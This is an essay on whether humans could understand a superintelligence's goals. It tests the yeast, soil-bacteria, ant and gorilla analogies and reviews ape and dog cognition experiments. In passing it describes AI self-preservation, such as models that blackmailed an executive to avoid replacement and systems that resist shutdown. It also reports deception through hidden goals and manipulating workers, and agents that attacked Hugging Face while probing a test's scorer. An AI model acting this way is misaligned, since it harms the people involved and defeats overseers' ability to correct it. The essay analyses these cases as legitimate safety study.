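# Could Humans Understand a Superintelligence's Goals? The Argument from Yeast, Bacteria and Other Animals

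## What the question asks

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that people could not understand a superintelligence's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those who make the claim usually compare people to yeast in a brewery. The yeast turns sugar into alcohol for the brewery's profit, but no yeast cell could understand that purpose, even if someone explained it.

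People often add a second claim to the first, that such a system would not care about us and might harm us as builders harm the bacteria in the soil they dig up. The two claims are independent, since a vet may be very careful of a cat that has no idea what the vet is trying to do, and a machine whose purpose we fully understood might still destroy a town in pursuing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would probably kill us all, worry almost entirely about the second claim. In an online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject the story in which a machine wipes people out because it misread an instruction. They argue that a machine capable of that would predict the world well enough to know exactly what its operators meant, and they fear that it would not care.

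An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives filing tax returns as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone feels a drive to do it, but trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things a person wants. The claim about incomprehensible goals concerns final goals. Someone watching a machine gather computers and electricity might understand that it wants them but have no idea what it wants them for.

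### Four ways a goal can escape us

People who say "we could not understand its goals" may have any of four situations in mind.

The most radical possibility is a goal beyond our concepts, one that no human could grasp even after the best possible explanation. Nobody can give a direct example, because a goal that somebody could spell out would be one that humans can grasp. The examples therefore all involve less intelligent organisms. A dog whose owner is working to pay off a mortgage has no concept of debt or banks, and no amount of explaining will give it one.

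A strange goal is one that anyone can state in plain words but no human would hold. Bostrom gives three examples: counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), calculating the decimals of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible. The third has become the field's standard example, known as the paperclip maximiser.

A goal can also be unknown, meaning that we could understand it but have not identified it, because training produced it and nobody wrote it down. Suppose a company trains an assistant to satisfy customers and measures success by their ratings. The finished system's goal might be satisfied customers, high ratings, or some third thing that accompanied both during training. Each possible goal can be stated in a sentence, but the company does not know which one the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster to come from such goals, with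 a system taking actions nobody asked for as a complicated result of how people trained it.

Finally, a hidden goal is one we could understand but the system conceals. Bostrom comes close to describing one with his example of an agent that wants only decimals of pi. It may cooperate with people while this yields more decimals, and turn on them as soon as it expects to get more by destroying them. Bostrom does not say that the agent lies, but its cooperation could look just like goodwill, and if it expects people to shut it down once they learn what it wants, it has a reason to conceal its goal.

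A goal can be strange, unknown and hidden all at once, but evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others. The paperclip maximiser is the best example. Its goal is strange, but a ten-year-old can understand it, so the example doesn't show that a superintelligence's goals would be incomprehensible.

If anything, hidden goals are evidence against the radical claim. When investigators catch a system concealing its goal and can say what the goal is, they have shown that they can understand at least that one.

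The hardest cases to tell apart are an unknown goal and a goal beyond our concepts. If researchers studied a system for years and still could not identify its goal, they could not tell from that failure whether their tools were poor or no tool would help. The failure would be slight evidence that the goal was beyond our concepts, since we would expect failure in that case. But we would also expect it if the problem were merely hard, and most hard problems in science have looked this way for a time.

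### What counts as understanding a goal

"Understanding" is just as ambiguous. Someone who claims to understand a system's goal may mean that they can state it, that they can predict behaviour from it, that they can see why anyone would want it, or that they have checked that the system has it. A person can easily do some of these without the rest.

Bostrom borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. We can state his preference exactly and predict that he will schedule painful dental work for a Tuesday, but we can't see why the preference appeals to him. I suspect that much of the puzzlement over paperclip maximisers is also about the appeal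 of their goal, which doesn't make their behaviour any harder to predict.

Conversely, people can know a machine's goal without being able to predict its particular actions. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a goal that anyone could state. Its engineers could check that goal because, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, people understood the program's code in all its specifics. Yet in their 1996 match, the machine stunned Kasparov by offering a pawn he thought no computer would give up. Bostrom expects this gap to be larger with a superintelligence, because it could devise plans that no human would think of, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered.

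Checking whether a system has a particular goal is a separate task from understanding that goal. A system may tell its users that it wants to help them, but the claim may be false. An engineer could check Deep Blue's goal by reading its program, but a goal that emerged from training isn't written in any line of code. People are also poor at identifying their own goals. Bostrom remarks that humans often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

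The radical claim is about the first ability. If no human can even state a goal and understand it, nobody can reason forward from it or check for it by name. Some prediction might still be possible, because agents with very different final goals may need similar means, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He grants that a superintelligence might be partly opaque to human analysis but denies that this makes its behaviour impossible to predict.

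### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reason for expecting a machine's goals to differ from ours is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end.

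The "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth wanting, and would then want it. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Philosophers have disputed the thesis, but critics sometimes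 take it to claim more than it does. It is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

Even so, it shifts the burden of argument. Bostrom suggests that an alien would probably care about food, temperature, injury and offspring, because evolution would have shaped it as it shaped us. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. People easily overlook this, which he illustrates with an example from Yudkowsky of old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and didn't consider what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be curious, benevolent or modest because it is wise makes the same mistake.

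So anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will have human-like goals has to explain what would cause it to have them. In 2012, Bostrom suggested two possibilities. Designers might succeed in building in the goals they intend, or engineers might copy a human brain in enough detail that the copy has the original person's motives. Companies have since trained large language models on enormous quantities of human writing, and this training is a serious third possibility.

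The thesis gives little support to the radical claim. If goals beyond our concepts exist, a superintelligence could presumably have one, but the thesis gives no reason to think they exist. Bostrom's examples are all simple, and he argues that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, which is a reason to expect strange goals rather than goals beyond our concepts.

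### How the idea developed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first one would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition assumes that people could understand what the machine told them.

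The doubt about that came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that authors who tried to write seriously about the future had begun to feel "an opaque wall" across it, because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable. He distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in kind. To convey the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. Only the strong kind gives much support to the idea of goals beyond our concepts, since a faster human might want ordinary things. Vinge acknowledged the limits of his evidence about what would follow the arrival of such minds, writing, "I have only analogies to point to".

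Yudkowsky (2006) warned at the start of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The draft chapter was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His essays of that year were more hopeful about what an outsider could learn. In *Recognizing Intelligence* he imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of unknown purpose, with meshing gears and superconducting cables. A visitor could tell that something intelligent had made it, because gears solve the problem of transmitting force, whatever the force is for. The inference works only if the makers' goals have some regularity. If the goals changed at random from moment to moment, the visitor could recognise neither them nor the intelligence.

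Bostrom's 2012 paper and 2014 book turned these scattered thoughts into named theses. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated every mind as a piece of software and argued that the space of possible minds is infinite. His argument allows for very alien minds but doesn't show that any of them would have a goal we could not grasp. In 2019 he argued that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will fail to understand some of the explanations they do receive, which is closer to Vinge's wall. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned the emphasis to indifference.

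Events in 2026 have made the question less remote. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how a swarm of the company's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. That motive is simple to state, but investigators had to reconstruct it after the break-in.

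## The analogies with yeast, soil bacteria, ants and gorillas

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had only analogies, and many popular arguments about a superintelligence's goals still rely on them. Speakers compare people with yeast, soil bacteria, ants or gorillas. These comparisons lead to separate conclusions, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest, but speakers often treat the organisms as interchangeable.

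### The arguments written out

The yeast argument is about understanding:

1. Yeast in a brewery serves the brewer's plan to make and sell beer.
2. No yeast cell could understand that plan, however well someone explained it.
3. The yeast fails because the brewer is so much more intelligent than it is.
4. A superintelligence would exceed people by a similar margin.
5. Therefore, people could not understand a superintelligence's plans, however well it explained them.

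The conclusion is that the system would have goals we have no concepts for. Those goals may or may not be bad for us. Brewers, for example, feed their yeast and keep it at a comfortable temperature because they need it alive to make beer. The argument depends on its third premise, but people who tell the story usually leave it out.

The argument from soil bacteria is about harm:

1. Builders who dig foundations kill bacteria in the soil.
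2. They do this without malice, because they give the interests of bacteria no weight.
3. A superintelligence might give people's interests no weight either, and its projects might destroy things that people need to live.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence could kill people without malice.

The harm to the soil bacteria doesn't depend on the builder's goal being hard to understand. Digging a cellar would harm them just as much if they knew what it was for. The example shows only that harm can occur without malice, but that is enough to answer anyone who thinks we would be safe from a machine as long as it didn't hate us. It doesn't show how likely such harm is, which depends on the third premise.

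People use ants to argue for both conclusions at once:

1. Ants in the path of a new road cannot understand what a road is for.
2. The engineers do not hate ants, but they will not move the road to save an anthill.
3. A superintelligence would stand to people as engineers stand to ants.
4. Therefore, people could neither understand its projects nor count on it to spare them.

The third premise includes both a similarity in understanding and a similarity in concern, so a listener who is convinced of one can easily end up believing both.

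The gorilla argument is about power:

1. Gorillas are physically stronger than people.
2. Even so, the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.
3. The reason is that people are more intelligent.
4. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people.
5. Therefore, our survival would depend more on the superintelligence than on us.

A species at another's mercy may fare well or badly. People cut down gorillas' forests, but they also pay rangers to protect the gorillas. We could also be at a machine's mercy and still understand it completely, as a prisoner may understand his jailer.

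### Where the comparisons come from

The yeast story began as a joke about the meaning of life, and it mentions no machines. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Breakfast of Champions* (1973), the fictional science-fiction writer Kilgore Trout has written a story in which two pieces of yeast discuss what life might be for while they eat sugar and suffocate in their own waste. They are not intelligent enough to guess that they are making champagne. The joke depends on the yeasts trying and failing to understand, so Vonnegut had to give them language and curiosity. Pinsent's *Nothing Sacred, Nothing Gained* uses the passage as the epigraph to an essay on the novel.

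Nobody seems to know who first applied the comparison to artificial intelligence, or who came up with the version about bacteria on a building site.

The ant analogies have better-known proponents. In a 2015 essay on his blog *Wait But Why*, Tim Urban drew intelligence as a staircase, with ants near the bottom, chimpanzees and people further up, and room for machines above. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper, he argued, but it will never understand that people built it, and we would be similarly lost before a machine a few steps above us. In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris used ants to make a point about concern rather than comprehension. He said that we don't hate ants and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but that we destroy them without hesitation when we want to build where they live.

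Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, grants that within 200 years we might seem like ants to superintelligent machines, which might dispose of us inadvertently. He compares this to how little we worry about destroying a hornets' nest. But he doubts that machines would have reason to compete with us for the Earth's surface, because computers do best in a cold vacuum and people need a warm, wet planet.

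Stock's longer scenario is closer to Vonnegut's story of yeast making champagne, with people in place of the yeast. He imagines a machine of middling intelligence that wants more electricity, memory and chips, and gets them by convincing people that supplying these things is their own idea. He then observes that people are already working long hours to build data centres and power stations. People have the concepts to understand this machine's goal, since Stock explains it in a few sentences. The workers in his scenario fail to see it because the machine deceives them.

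The gorilla analogy comes from Bostrom, who used it in the preface to *Superintelligence* and again in a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR. The preface also mentions an important difference between our position and that of the gorillas: "we get to build the stuff."

### Testing the yeast argument

In an argument from analogy, we infer that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. Suppose researchers find that a drug damages the livers of mice and infer that it would damage ours. The inference is good if mice and people break down the drug in the same way. Other similarities and differences between mice and people don't matter if they have no connection with the liver. To assess such an argument, we need to know what produces the result in the first case, whether the second case shares that cause, and whether anything in the second case would prevent the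 result.

The result in the first case is that yeast does not understand the brewer. A yeast cell has proteins in its outer membrane that respond to sugar, and when sugar is present the cell switches on the genes it needs to take more in. It then breaks down each molecule of glucose into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

The cell lives on the energy this releases until the sugar runs out or the alcohol poisons it. Nothing in the process represents a purpose, the brewer's or anyone else's, and the cell has no concept of sugar.

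The size of the gap in intelligence between yeast and a brewer makes no difference to whether the yeast understands him. Yeast would understand a dim apprentice no better than it understands a master brewer. Wild yeast fermenting a fallen pear behaves in much the same way, though there is no brewer and no plan to understand. Yeast, like the barrel, fails to understand the brewer because it does not understand anything. The third premise is therefore false, and without it the argument gives no reason to expect people to fail as yeast does.

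A defender could drop that premise and claim only that people might lack some particular capacity, as yeast lacks all of them. That is possible, but yeast is poor evidence for it, because people differ from yeast in ways that affect understanding. Someone who gets lost in an explanation can say where and ask for it again in other words. People also have theories about things that nobody can picture, such as curved space-time. And they pool what they know, so a manufacturer's staff can build and repair an airliner even though no single engineer understands every part of it. A goal would be beyond all human understanding only if all these methods failed.

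People also build the system. Engineers can copy it, run the same test on it a thousand times, or change one part and see what happens, while yeast can't do any of this to a brewer. But this access doesn't guarantee that people will understand what they find.

Finally, companies train today's language models on human writing, so many of the models' concepts probably start out as ours. Humans did not learn their concepts from yeast. This difference is a strong reason not to apply the analogy to current models, but a weaker one for a superintelligence, which might have learned mostly from its own experience or from other machines.

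Yeast may still be a useful illustration of how a mind that lacks the concepts for something may not notice that anything is missing. The fact that we have never noticed such a gap in our own thinking is therefore only weak evidence that we have none. To learn more, we would need to study creatures that represent some of what people are doing but not the rest, which is why experiments on dogs and apes are more informative than anything about yeast.

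The argument from soil bacteria passes the same kind of test much more easily. If we replace the bacteria with a family of voles, which have minds and can feel pain, the digger will still kill them. The harm occurs because the project takes up the ground and the builder gives no weight to whoever lives in it. Both could also be true of a superintelligence's projects. Two differences might protect us, however. People can notice the digger and object, and a superintelligence might need us, as the builder needs his gut bacteria to help digest food.

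### Is intelligence a single scale?

The fourth premise of the yeast argument, that a superintelligence would exceed people by a similar margin, assumes that we can rank minds and measure the distances between them. Kelly (2017), in the *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies that we can. He complains that technical people draw intelligence as if it were loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine something louder still. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, which he rejects because bacteria, like every species alive today, have three billion years of successful reproduction behind them and so are as evolved as we are.

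Kelly then names eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and points out that there is no scientific way to rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He concludes that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

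The best reply is that one mind can exceed another even if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. Suppose we score minds on each ability and say that A exceeds B if A scores higher on every one. A squirrel might score 9 for acorn memory and 1 for language, while a person scores 3 and 9, so neither exceeds the other. But a machine that scored 10 on both would exceed them both. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires roughly this kind of lead across all abilities, which doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

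However, the reply does not restore the fourth premise. To say that a machine exceeds us by as much as we exceed yeast, we would have to add up the gaps in different abilities, and we have no common unit for abilities as different as remembering where acorns are buried and using grammar. Urban's staircase has the same problem, because the heights of its steps assume a single scale. Kelly's objection therefore weakens the yeast argument more than it weakens the idea of superintelligence.

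Kelly also argues against superintelligence itself, on the grounds that engineers always face trade-offs. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no one machine can beat an average human at everything, and he expects the same of artificial minds. This hardly affects the gorilla argument, because gorillas face groups of people with chainsaws and rifles, not one person who is better than they are at everything. A collection of specialised systems might put us in the same position if they worked together.

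People who believe a superintelligence's goals would be incomprehensible might welcome another part of Kelly's essay. He recommends thinking of AI as an alien intelligence and predicts that people will invent ways of thinking found nowhere in nature, just as they invented propeller planes, which fly like no bird. If he is right, a mind could be hard to understand because it is different from ours, even if it isn't "above" us. But his example gives them little support, because any engineering student can understand a propeller even though no animal has one.

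### Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the whole subject in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether testing an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He considered this a legitimate concern, because fusing two nitrogen nuclei releases energy, and the physicists had to establish whether the reaction could sustain itself. The example is a good standard for judging the animal comparisons, because the physicists knew which reaction they feared and how much energy it released, while someone who fears superintelligence because of what happens to ants has nothing equivalent to calculate with.

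Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts the talk's objection that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not talk a cat into a carrier. This is also an argument from analogy and should be tested the same way. People get cats into carriers every day by using food, towels and thick gloves rather than talking. Hawking could barely move because of motor neurone disease, but he could have asked someone else to do it. The example does show that even an intelligent mind has no control if it can't act on the world. That is a fair objection to the gorilla argument, whose third premise mentions only intelligence, but it offers little reassurance about a system that can send messages, spend money and run software.

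Cegłowski also called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0", a faith that promises immortality and a God you build yourself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in January 2017. The reply discusses whether the core idea is right separately from its broader implications. This separation matters because people can believe something true for the same reasons that others join a sect, so a comparison with religion doesn't show whether the belief is true.

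His complaint that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because companies have since tested whether their models will blackmail people or interfere with code. The complaint still applies to goals we have no concepts for, because experimenters couldn't describe such a goal in advance and so wouldn't know what to look for.

### What the gorillas leave out

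The most careful attack on the gorilla argument is a September 2026 essay called *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus. The author is tired of podcast guests who ask listeners to think of what people can do to animals and then imagine being the animal. He wants hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. In his view, the comparison leads listeners to picture themselves as helpless without identifying the abilities that would make them so. He also thinks the word "smarter" lets people move from being better at some task to being smarter in general, and then to choosing and pursuing a future of one's own, without giving the evidence each claim needs.

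He compares two definitions of intelligence to show how much depends on the word. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and warns that high scores at a task can simply reflect training and prior knowledge. Bostrom uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to an end. A machine might do well by one definition and badly by the other, and we can't tell from a comparison with gorillas which kind of intelligence gave people their power.

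History supports the complaint. People with brains like ours lived in Africa for hundreds of thousands of years without threatening gorillas with extinction. That threat came recently, with guns, commercial logging and a much larger human population. Individual intelligence had hardly changed, but people had accumulated tools and organised themselves in far greater numbers. So the third premise of the gorilla argument is at best incomplete. This isn't reassuring about AI, because software is easy to copy, and what one copy learns the others can often use.

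The essay's author largely supplies the best reply to it, which is Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence. A system might resist being shut down because it couldn't achieve its goal, whatever that was, if it were off. The author accepts that this is the strongest argument for danger, and that it doesn't depend on the gorilla analogy or on machines feeling fear. His reservation is that it assumes a system already pursues a goal. It doesn't show that any particular model has a stable goal, or that the model could defeat every attempt to restrain it.

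He treats evidence about real models in the same way. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models placed in a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an executive over an affair to try to avoid being replaced, although nobody had told them to. The author rejects the excuse that the models were just following orders. But he notes that the researchers deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and he denies that the result shows that a model has the interests of an animal. He does not find this reassuring, since a machine could harm people without caring about its own future.

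The gorilla analogy is therefore useful only as a counterexample to the assumption that whoever is stronger, or was there first, will stay in charge. It gives people who already accept that machines might become powerful no information about how that would happen, or how soon.

### How often people make these arguments

These comparisons are vivid, which may make them seem more central to the debate than they are. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides a rough check by examining what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme. The paper's September 2026 revision covers the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

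Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's views into "reasoning chains", each consisting of a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one. This yielded 1,943 conclusions. The models then grouped the optimistic and pessimistic chains separately, by the causal story they relied on. Two people checked 200 of the chains and found no invented content.

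These are the counts for the stories about human extinction that bear most closely on goals and understanding:

| Causal story | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| A gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| Alien minds evade human understanding | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |
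| AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten people | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI's indifference or curiosity protects people | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

The misaligned-goal story is the most common in the pessimists' catalogue, and it is much closer to the bacteria analogy than to the yeast analogy. According to this story, most possible goals leave no room for us, which could be true even if we understood every one of them. Our inability to understand a superintelligence's goals is the central point in only five chains.

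Some optimists also expect machines to be indifferent to us. Three guests argued that advanced machines might study us for a while, lose interest and leave us alone. They start from much the same premise as the argument from soil bacteria but reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect the machines to be busy elsewhere, much as builders never disturb most soil bacteria.

The counts show which arguments the guests of one podcast used, not whether those arguments are good. They are also counts of causal stories, so a guest who mentioned ants could appear in any of the first three rows. The results also depend on the procedure. The researchers looked for the point where each pair of opposing chains first diverged. In an earlier version of the study, which used fewer chains and a different method, 17% of these points in the extinction debate were disagreements about definitions, compared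 with 4% in the revised version.

In both versions, most of these disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and few are about values. In the revised version, 40% are about causes and 26% are about forecasts. The models had labelled one dispute "analogical" because two guests offered rival analogies for how AI behaves, but Truong and colleagues reclassified it as a disagreement about causes.

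## What animals understand of human purposes

It is only partly true that dogs and chimpanzees have little idea what people want, though anyone who compares us with them assumes it. Psychologists have tested this for decades, usually with hidden food.

### Gestures and intentions

In the object choice test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the animal see which, and then gives a hint. *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (Hare, Brown and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of this test for 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees. The experimenter reached towards the right container, stared at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine dogs used the hint to find the food, but only two chimpanzees did.

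Hare and colleagues tested pointing by comparing dogs with wolves, although people often retell the result above as one about pointing. With only a pointing finger to guide them, four of seven dogs did better than chance. None of the seven wolves did so individually with any of the hints, although people had raised them. But the wolves did as well as the dogs at remembering where they had seen someone hide food. Puppies between 9 and 26 weeks old could already follow a gaze combined with a point, even those raised in a kennel that saw people for only a few minutes a day. Hare and colleagues concluded that dogs acquired the skill during domestication, when animals that could read people had an advantage. *Cooperative communication with humans evolved to emerge early*, a 2021 comparison of dog and wolf puppies, also found that the dogs read gestures better but did about as well as the wolves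 on memory and self-control.

The result is a problem for the yeast argument, which assumes that a creature fails to understand people because it is so much less intelligent. Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, yet they did worse than dogs. They could probably see the hint, since they follow a person's gaze behind barriers and understand that a barrier can block someone's view. Herrmann (2006) suggests that apes have difficulty with the cooperative motive, the idea that someone is trying to tell them something useful. How well one species understands another may therefore depend on their shared history as well as on intelligence.

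Dogs may not understand the motive behind human pointing either. Some psychologists think dogs simply associate human limbs with food. That can't explain everything, because dogs generalise easily from pointing to other gestures. But a dog can follow a pointing finger without any idea why its owner is helping.

Chimpanzees do better when they have to judge what a person is trying to do. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested chimpanzees with a person who failed to give them food, sometimes because he was unwilling and sometimes because he was unable. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when he was unwilling. They got no food in either case, so the outcome alone can't explain the difference, though the person's movements might. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005)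 tested the same contrast in babies, using an adult who either teased them with a toy or accidentally dropped it. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient with the teasing adult, but six-month-olds showed no difference.

### What a person knows or wrongly believes

An observer can't always predict what a person will do from his goal alone. A man who wants his keys will look in his coat if he thinks they are there, even when they are on the table. To predict this, an observer has to keep track of the man's false belief as well as where the keys really are.

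Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tested this by showing apes short films and recording where they looked. In the first film, a man sees someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes indoors, and King Kong leaves. When the man comes back with a stick and walks between the haystacks, an ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look first at the one where he saw King Kong hide. Of the 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans shown the film, 30 looked at one haystack or the other, and 20 of those looked first at the expected one. If apes looked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

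A second film, in which King Kong steals a stone and hides it in a box, gave a clearer result. Of the 30 apes that watched it, 22 looked at one of the boxes, and 17 of those looked first at the box where the man believed the stone was. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in fifty.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. The supplement to the 2016 paper reports that when the same apes were shown the haystack film again, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in four. Another version, in which King Kong held the false belief, failed because most apes looked at neither haystack. They may have been staring at King Kong instead.

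A harder objection is that apes might be following a rule, such as "people search where they last saw the thing", without any idea of belief. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with 47 apes. Some first learned up close that they could see through a cloth barrier, while others learned that an identical-looking one was opaque. All then watched a film in which a man hid behind such a barrier while King Kong moved and removed an object. The groups did not differ in where they looked first, which had been the main measure in 2016. But apes that knew the barrier as opaque spent more of their looking time on the box where the man should have expected the object, and the other group showed no such bias. A rule about where people search can't easily explain that difference, because both groups saw the same film.

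This kind of test is also unreliable with people. The ape films copied a 2007 experiment on 20 two-year-olds, most of whom seemed to predict an adult's mistake. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated it with 160 toddlers in two laboratories, and the toddlers did not reliably anticipate the adult's action. So the ape results may be weaker than they looked in 2016, but an ape that fails such a test may still understand more than its gaze reveals. A 2017 experiment avoided this problem by measuring how apes helped a person instead of where they looked, and the apes also distinguished true from false beliefs.

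Bonobos can also act on what somebody doesn't know. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested three males, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, who each sat opposite a man and three cups. A second experimenter put food under one cup while the bonobo watched. A screen stood between the man and the cups, and in some trials it had a window that let him see where the food went. The man then waited ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it.

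Each bonobo had 24 trials in which the man had seen the food hidden and 24 in which he had not. The odds that a bonobo pointed were about three and a half times as high when he had not seen it (plausible range one and a half to eight times). The bonobos also pointed sooner, and usually at the right cup. Nyota pointed less when nobody was sitting opposite him, so he wasn't just reaching for the food.

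In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) suggests that the bonobos might have learned this from rewards. In the practice trials, the man always saw where the food went and handed it over without any pointing, and the trials with a window were almost identical. When he couldn't see, a bonobo that didn't point got food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the experiment, but that doesn't rule out earlier learning about people. Catherine Crockford, a primate researcher in Lyon, told Michigan Public (2025) that the study was a valuable contribution but that she wanted to see more individuals tested.

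Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that apes can tell what a person is trying to do and what he has seen. The evidence that they understand false beliefs is weaker. Call and Tomasello (2008) recall that they once concluded that chimpanzees do not understand goals or perceptions at all, but changed their minds as new experiments came in.

### An aim and the reason for it

On the most generous reading, Nyota knew that the man opposite him wanted to find the food and didn't know which cup it was under. But the man wanted to find it because he was taking part in an experiment. The experimenters wanted to compare two kinds of trial because psychologists had been arguing about the minds of apes for more than forty years.

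The man's immediate aim is to find the food, and the reason behind it is the experiment. An animal can often infer an aim from a reach, a glance or a failed attempt. To understand the reason, it would need concepts such as a hypothesis and a control condition, which it couldn't learn from anything in the room. No result described here suggests that an ape understood the reason, although none of the experiments tested for this. The limit is inferred from the concepts an ape would need.

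Nine-month-old babies are in much the same position. They can tell a teasing adult from a clumsy one, but they don't know they are taking part in research. Unlike the animals, they can have it explained to them when they grow up. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argue in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that the ability to share intentions distinguishes people from other apes, which also understand a good deal about intentional action. A child who joins in an adult's project can ask what it is for. Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether their bonobos wanted to change what the man knew or only what he did, so even the cup game may not have been a shared project in this sense.

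An animal that knows what a person is trying to do, but not why, can still predict that person's actions well until the reason leads the person to do something new. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken that correctly expects food from the farmer every morning, without knowing why he feeds it, until the morning he wrings its neck.

If we understood a superintelligence only as well as apes understand experimenters, we might recognise that it wanted a power station, and even that it was mistaken about where to find one, without knowing what the power was for. We would understand much more than the yeast story suggests, but the system's final goals would still be obscure to us.

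### A difference of kind or of degree

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds was one of degree and not of kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagree in *Darwin's mistake*, arguing that only humans come close to what the computer scientist Allen Newell called a physical symbol system, which builds structured expressions out of symbols and can rearrange them by rule.

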